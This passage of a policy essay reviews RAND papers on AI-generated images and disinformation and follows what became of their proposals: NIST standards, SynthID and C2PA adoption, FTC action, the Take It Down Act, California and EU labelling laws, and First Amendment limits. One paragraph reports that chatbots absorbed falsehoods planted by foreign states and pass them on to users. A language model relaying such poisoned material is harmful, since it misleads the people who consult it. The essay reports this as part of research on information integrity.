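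According to NIST, nearly 50 organisations and individuals commented on the draft, including Adobe, RAND and the C2PA coalition. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a data protection nonprofit, agreed with NIST that provenance has to be balanced against privacy but wanted much more research on how to do it. It asked how a person's right to delete their data could apply to metadata that others have already copied. It also urged NIST to coordinate with agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which was working on rules against impersonation, and to consider immersive environments, where fakes may be more persuasive.

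On 20 November 2024, the day the final report came out, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. NIST's fact sheet on the new international network of AI safety institutes lists the contributions:

| Funder | Commitment (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| United States, through its foreign aid agency USAID | 3.8 million for the fiscal year |
| Knight Foundation | 3 million |
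| South Korea | 1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | 1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund | 1 million |
| Omidyar Network | 250,000 |

The total is about $11.3 million, counting only one year of South Korea's and Australia's contributions. The American share was for wider work on responsible AI in USAID's partner countries, and synthetic content was only part of that work.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, two months after the announcement. The report is still on NIST's website. Its measures were voluntary, so the revocation did not relieve companies of any obligation, but it ended the order's instructions to develop standards on synthetic content for the government's own use. The administration dismantled USAID later that year, so it is doubtful that the American money was spent as planned. The Korean, Australian and private commitments did not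 depend on the order.

### Deployment in 2026

Companies have continued without it. Google had watermarked over 10 billion pieces of content when it announced its detector portal in 2025 (Google, *SynthID Detector*). By May 2026 the total had passed 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). Google opened the portal to the public on 6 October. It recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Rijo stresses that finding no mark doesn't prove a human made the file.

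C2PA has also reached phones sooner than readers of NIST's cautious assessment might have expected. Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone with C2PA credentials built in, according to daily.dev's summary of a Google announcement, and Meta planned to label photographs with camera credentials on Instagram. TikTok said in July it was joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Disclosure rules in California and the European Union, which were due to start on 2 August, have added legal pressure, according to Reichertz's *Califórnia e Europa irão impor a rotulagem obrigatória de conteúdo gerado* (2026).

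Marking AI-generated content has grown much faster than checking it. By May 2026, people had used the Gemini app for 50 million verifications, about one for every 2,000 images and videos that Google had marked. Many marked pictures never circulate, so the ratio exaggerates the gap, but few people are likely to check each picture they scroll past. Chandra wanted platforms to show users provenance information, and Meta's plan for Instagram is closer to that than a portal where people have to upload files themselves.

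## Disinformation, elections and rules for companies

A provenance label can expose a fake picture, but much propaganda contains none. Propagandists can also lie in words, or publish true material and lie only about who they are. According to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, people spread disinformation to deceive, and it becomes misinformation when someone unaware of that purpose passes it on. A fake photograph that a bot account posts as disinformation can therefore become misinformation when a worried voter shares it. Parliament of Australia's *Information disorder* (2026) adds a third category, malinformation, which usually means genuine information released to do harm, such as a stolen private email.

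An influence operation is different because its defining feature is a hidden actor. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how people in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel with an index that rated Russia favorably. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copies, some credited to the wrong authors. A watermark detector would have been little help because the copied articles were genuine.

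### The threats in the information-integrity paper

Helmus and Chandra start from truth decay, RAND researchers' term for a decline in the role of facts and analysis in public life, which began before generative AI. They write that generative AI creates new ways to misuse information, both maliciously and unwittingly, with consequences for elections and more power for dangerous nonstate groups. RAND's *Supporting Veterans Exposed to Environmental Hazards* (2024), a newsletter issue that also covered their paper, described the paper's question as how large language models (systems that generate text) and deepfakes might accelerate existing harms.

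Generative AI accelerates disinformation differently in each medium. With text, a propagandist can produce hundreds of differently worded comments in several languages without hiring fluent writers. A generated image can look like evidence of an event. Cloned audio can imitate a trusted person over the telephone, where the listener has no picture to check. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the coming primary, which Biden won. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible $6 million, although a jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges. New America's *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* describes how sexual deepfakes can also have political targets.

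Later evidence mostly supports the claim of acceleration. Helmus (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, wrote that memes, fake news pages and angry Facebook posts had already damaged confidence in US elections. The Atlantic Council (2024) described an emerging expert consensus that AI would, in the short term, make old threats more common and easier to carry out. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that propagandists became more efficient by using AI to work across languages and evade human and automated detection.

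The idea fits chatbots less well. They have absorbed falsehoods planted by Russia, China and Iran, according to Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025). The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) adds that language models sometimes link directly to material from foreign operations. The reader then gets the falsehood from a tool they chose to consult and never sees the account that planted it.

The policies that Helmus and Chandra survey include social media reform, media literacy and federal standards for AI-generated content. RAND says in its summary that policymakers may want to combine several tools, because no single one is likely to be enough. That is sensible, but it doesn't help a government with a limited budget decide what to fund first. Some of the tools can also backfire. In Tulin and Pantazi's experiment, reported in *Echoes of Doubt*, participants watched videos about how ChatGPT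 and Midjourney can create political disinformation or art. Afterwards they were more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true from false. Such general distrust can lead people to reject real news along with the fakes.

### Whether any of this changes votes

There is now little doubt that states use generative AI for propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports also described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves.

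In an operation that OpenAI named Fish Food, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes such differences mainly to how popular the posting accounts were. The Burke Institute's posts typically got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed this operation at the lower end of the third category on the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. OpenAI's reports cover only the operations it caught. They are good evidence that these operations used AI but weaker evidence of their reach, and they don't measure effects on votes.

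Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes. They say politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more in the elections of 2023 and 2024. Their argument is based largely on how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. Spending in the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion, yet a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. When researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

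This is strong evidence against the idea that large numbers of cheaply made fakes will swing an election by themselves. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because arguing with one for several minutes is very different from scrolling past an advert. Most studies of AI persuasion tested fixed passages of text, and Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* warns that conversation appears substantially more persuasive.

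In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election, and measured their candidate preference on a 100-point scale. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of video adverts tested in earlier presidential elections. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland shifted opposition voters by around 10 points.

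A shift of a few points on a preference scale does not mean that the same percentage of people changed their vote. The participants had also agreed to have the conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. A chatbot that changed the vote of 2 in 100 users would change 4 votes in 10,000 if 1 voter in 50 used it. If half of all voters used it, it would change 100 in 10,000, enough to decide a close election. The effect on an election therefore depends heavily on how many people ask chatbots about politics and whether anyone has biased the answers.

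Lai, Nimmo and colleagues argue in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that good policy is extremely hard to develop without measuring AI's material effects. Chandra's proposals for platform reports and researcher access would help provide those measurements, and the case for them doesn't require proof that AI has already swung an election.

### The 2023 voluntary commitments

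In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised at the White House to test models before release, share information about risks and develop ways, such as watermarks, for users to know when content is AI-generated. More companies joined later, but Midjourney did not. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market.

Chandra sees benefits in voluntary commitments, because companies cooperate more readily, share information and can revise their methods as the technology changes. But she writes that such commitments "are not enough to hold private entities accountable", and that without common standards and some regulation of social media, policy on image authenticity will be "a toothless endeavor". The spread of SynthID and C2PA since then partly supports the voluntary approach. It doesn't resolve the accountability problem,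 because a company that stops using a watermark faces no penalty under the commitments.

### What became of her proposals

Unlike the information-integrity paper, the image paper proposes a programme for the US government, beginning with NIST. Chandra considers NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations, too vague to apply to AI images. She wants testable standards, for example on how well a watermark resists removal and how provenance tools ask for a user's permission. NIST doesn't enforce standards, so her plan depends on Congress making them binding, especially for large developers.

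In July 2024, senators introduced the COPIED Act, a bill close to this design that would have directed NIST to develop standards for provenance, watermarking and detection. It lapsed, and its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, but it had not become law by the end of that year. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation from the Risk Management Framework. It also suggested that NIST turn its work on deepfake forensics into a voluntary benchmark for use in legal cases. This would leave NIST a much narrower role in judging fakes than Chandra had proposed.

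She also wanted the Department of Commerce to form a working group on the harms of AI images, with members from government, industry and civil society. The nearest equivalent was the AI Safety Institute's consortium, which Commerce announced in February 2024. It had more than 200 members and included a group on synthetic content. When Commerce renamed the institute in 2025, it emphasized risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

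Chandra proposed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigate harmful image generators and fine companies that profit from nonconsensual AI pornography. In November 2023 the agency had authorised its staff to issue legally binding demands for documents and testimony about AI products, a power that lasts ten years. She also wanted the FTC to study how AI images deceive consumers and share the results across government.

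In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. It set aside the resulting order in December 2025, citing the administration's AI policy. That decision makes it harder to expect the agency to pursue the maker of an image generator over what its users produce.

Congress gave the FTC a new role in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and the FTC can act against those that don't. This is the clearest federal progress on Chandra's proposals, because it provides the legal recourse she considered essential for such images. But the law applies to people who publish the images and to platforms, while Chandra also wanted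 penalties for companies that sell the generators. It also covers real photographs, which fits the argument in ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024) that general laws, such as those on revenge porn, are the best way to address some concerns about AI.

Chandra wanted very large platforms to publish reports twice a year. They would disclose:

- how many harmful AI-generated images spread, and how many the platform removed
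- trends in each type of harm, such as disinformation and sexual content
- how many users engaged with confirmed AI-generated misinformation or disinformation
- how much AI-generated content was political disinformation
- where the harms originated

She modeled her proposal on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report on content moderation twice a year. Those reports don't include all the figures on AI images that she called for, and Congress has not created an equivalent requirement.

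Her figures would also be hard to interpret. A platform can count only the AI images it finds, and detectors miss many. If it reports 10,000 harmful images in one period and 20,000 in the next, abuse may have doubled, or the platform may have improved its detector. Chandra hopes reporting would encourage companies to build strong trust and safety teams, but a company that searched less carefully would find fewer harmful images and look better. The reports would need to include error rates and search methods, which she doesn't ask for.

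Mandatory provenance disclosure has advanced furthest outside Washington. Chandra proposed that platforms and large AI developers give users access to provenance data on AI images, following NIST standards but choosing the technical details themselves. California's AI Transparency Act is close to this proposal. It requires companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure in the output and offer a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. The state moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added a requirement that, from January 2027, large platforms show users the provenance data they find and not knowingly remove it.

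The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The disclosure rule doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts a deepfake for fun may not have to label it, but the generator's provider must still mark the file.

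Chandra's last proposals concern two bills, which she describes as "existing social media regulation" although neither was law. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have given researchers access to platform data once the National Science Foundation approved their projects. Companies that refused would have faced FTC action and could have lost protection under Section 230, which shields platforms from most liability for what users post. The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act would have required large platforms to assess risks, including risks to elections, and submit to audits.

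The second bill dated from February 2022 and lapsed in January 2023, more than a year before her paper appeared. The version of the first bill that she cites lapsed in January 2025. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to track how posts spread. The EU has comparable rules on researcher access, risk assessment and audits. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to data.

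### Free speech, politics and the limits of enforcement

US courts have already considered a measure similar to Chandra's twice-yearly reports. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court found that the requirements probably violated the First Amendment. California agreed not to enforce them. Reporting the amount of "political disinformation" would also make a platform take a public position on disputed speech. Chandra doesn't discuss the First Amendment in the image paper.

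Her provenance proposal is easier to defend because the name of the tool that made an image is a fact, and stating it doesn't require judging whether the message is true. Section 230 also limits what states can do. In August 2025, a federal judge cited it in striking down a California law that required platforms to block or label deceptive election deepfakes. A federal law, as Chandra proposed, could avoid that conflict but would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

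The danger of politicised enforcement has grown since Chandra wrote. She concedes that the FTC "often gets politicized in Congress" but maintains that it is well placed to act. In February 2025, under new leadership, the agency opened an inquiry into "tech censorship", asking whether platforms had wrongly restricted users for their views. An administration could use the same investigative powers to discourage the moderation that Chandra wants to strengthen. The Take It Down Act carries a related risk because a platform facing its 48-hour deadline may delete lawful material to be safe. In March 2025, President Trump told Congress that he planned to use the law for himself.

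Civil society, the third partner in Chandra's working group, has less capacity to resist such pressure. Jackson (2025), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the US Information Integrity Field*, describes a field in disarray after it lost government funding and its researchers came under political attack. Technology companies had also stalled or reversed their own efforts. Chandra's papers propose no safeguard against a hostile enforcer. Narrow statutory definitions and independent audits would help, and one of the bills she supported already included such audits.

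Chandra has a better answer on costs. She aims her reporting rules at very large platforms and wants NIST to test standards with companies in a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial) before the standards become binding. California's threshold of a million users also protects small developers. Size thresholds make sense for labelling duties, but much less for rules against abuse, because a small app made to undress people in photos can do more harm than a large general image editor.

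Open models are the hardest problem for all of these rules. The EU's labelling duties cover open-source generators, and California requires developers who license their models to make licensees keep the hidden disclosure. Neither can do much about someone who removes the marking code from a private copy. Chandra calls the problem "daunting" and returns to her argument for labelling trusted content. Such labels wouldn't have stopped the Chinese operation against Japan's prime minister, which apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help its organisers.
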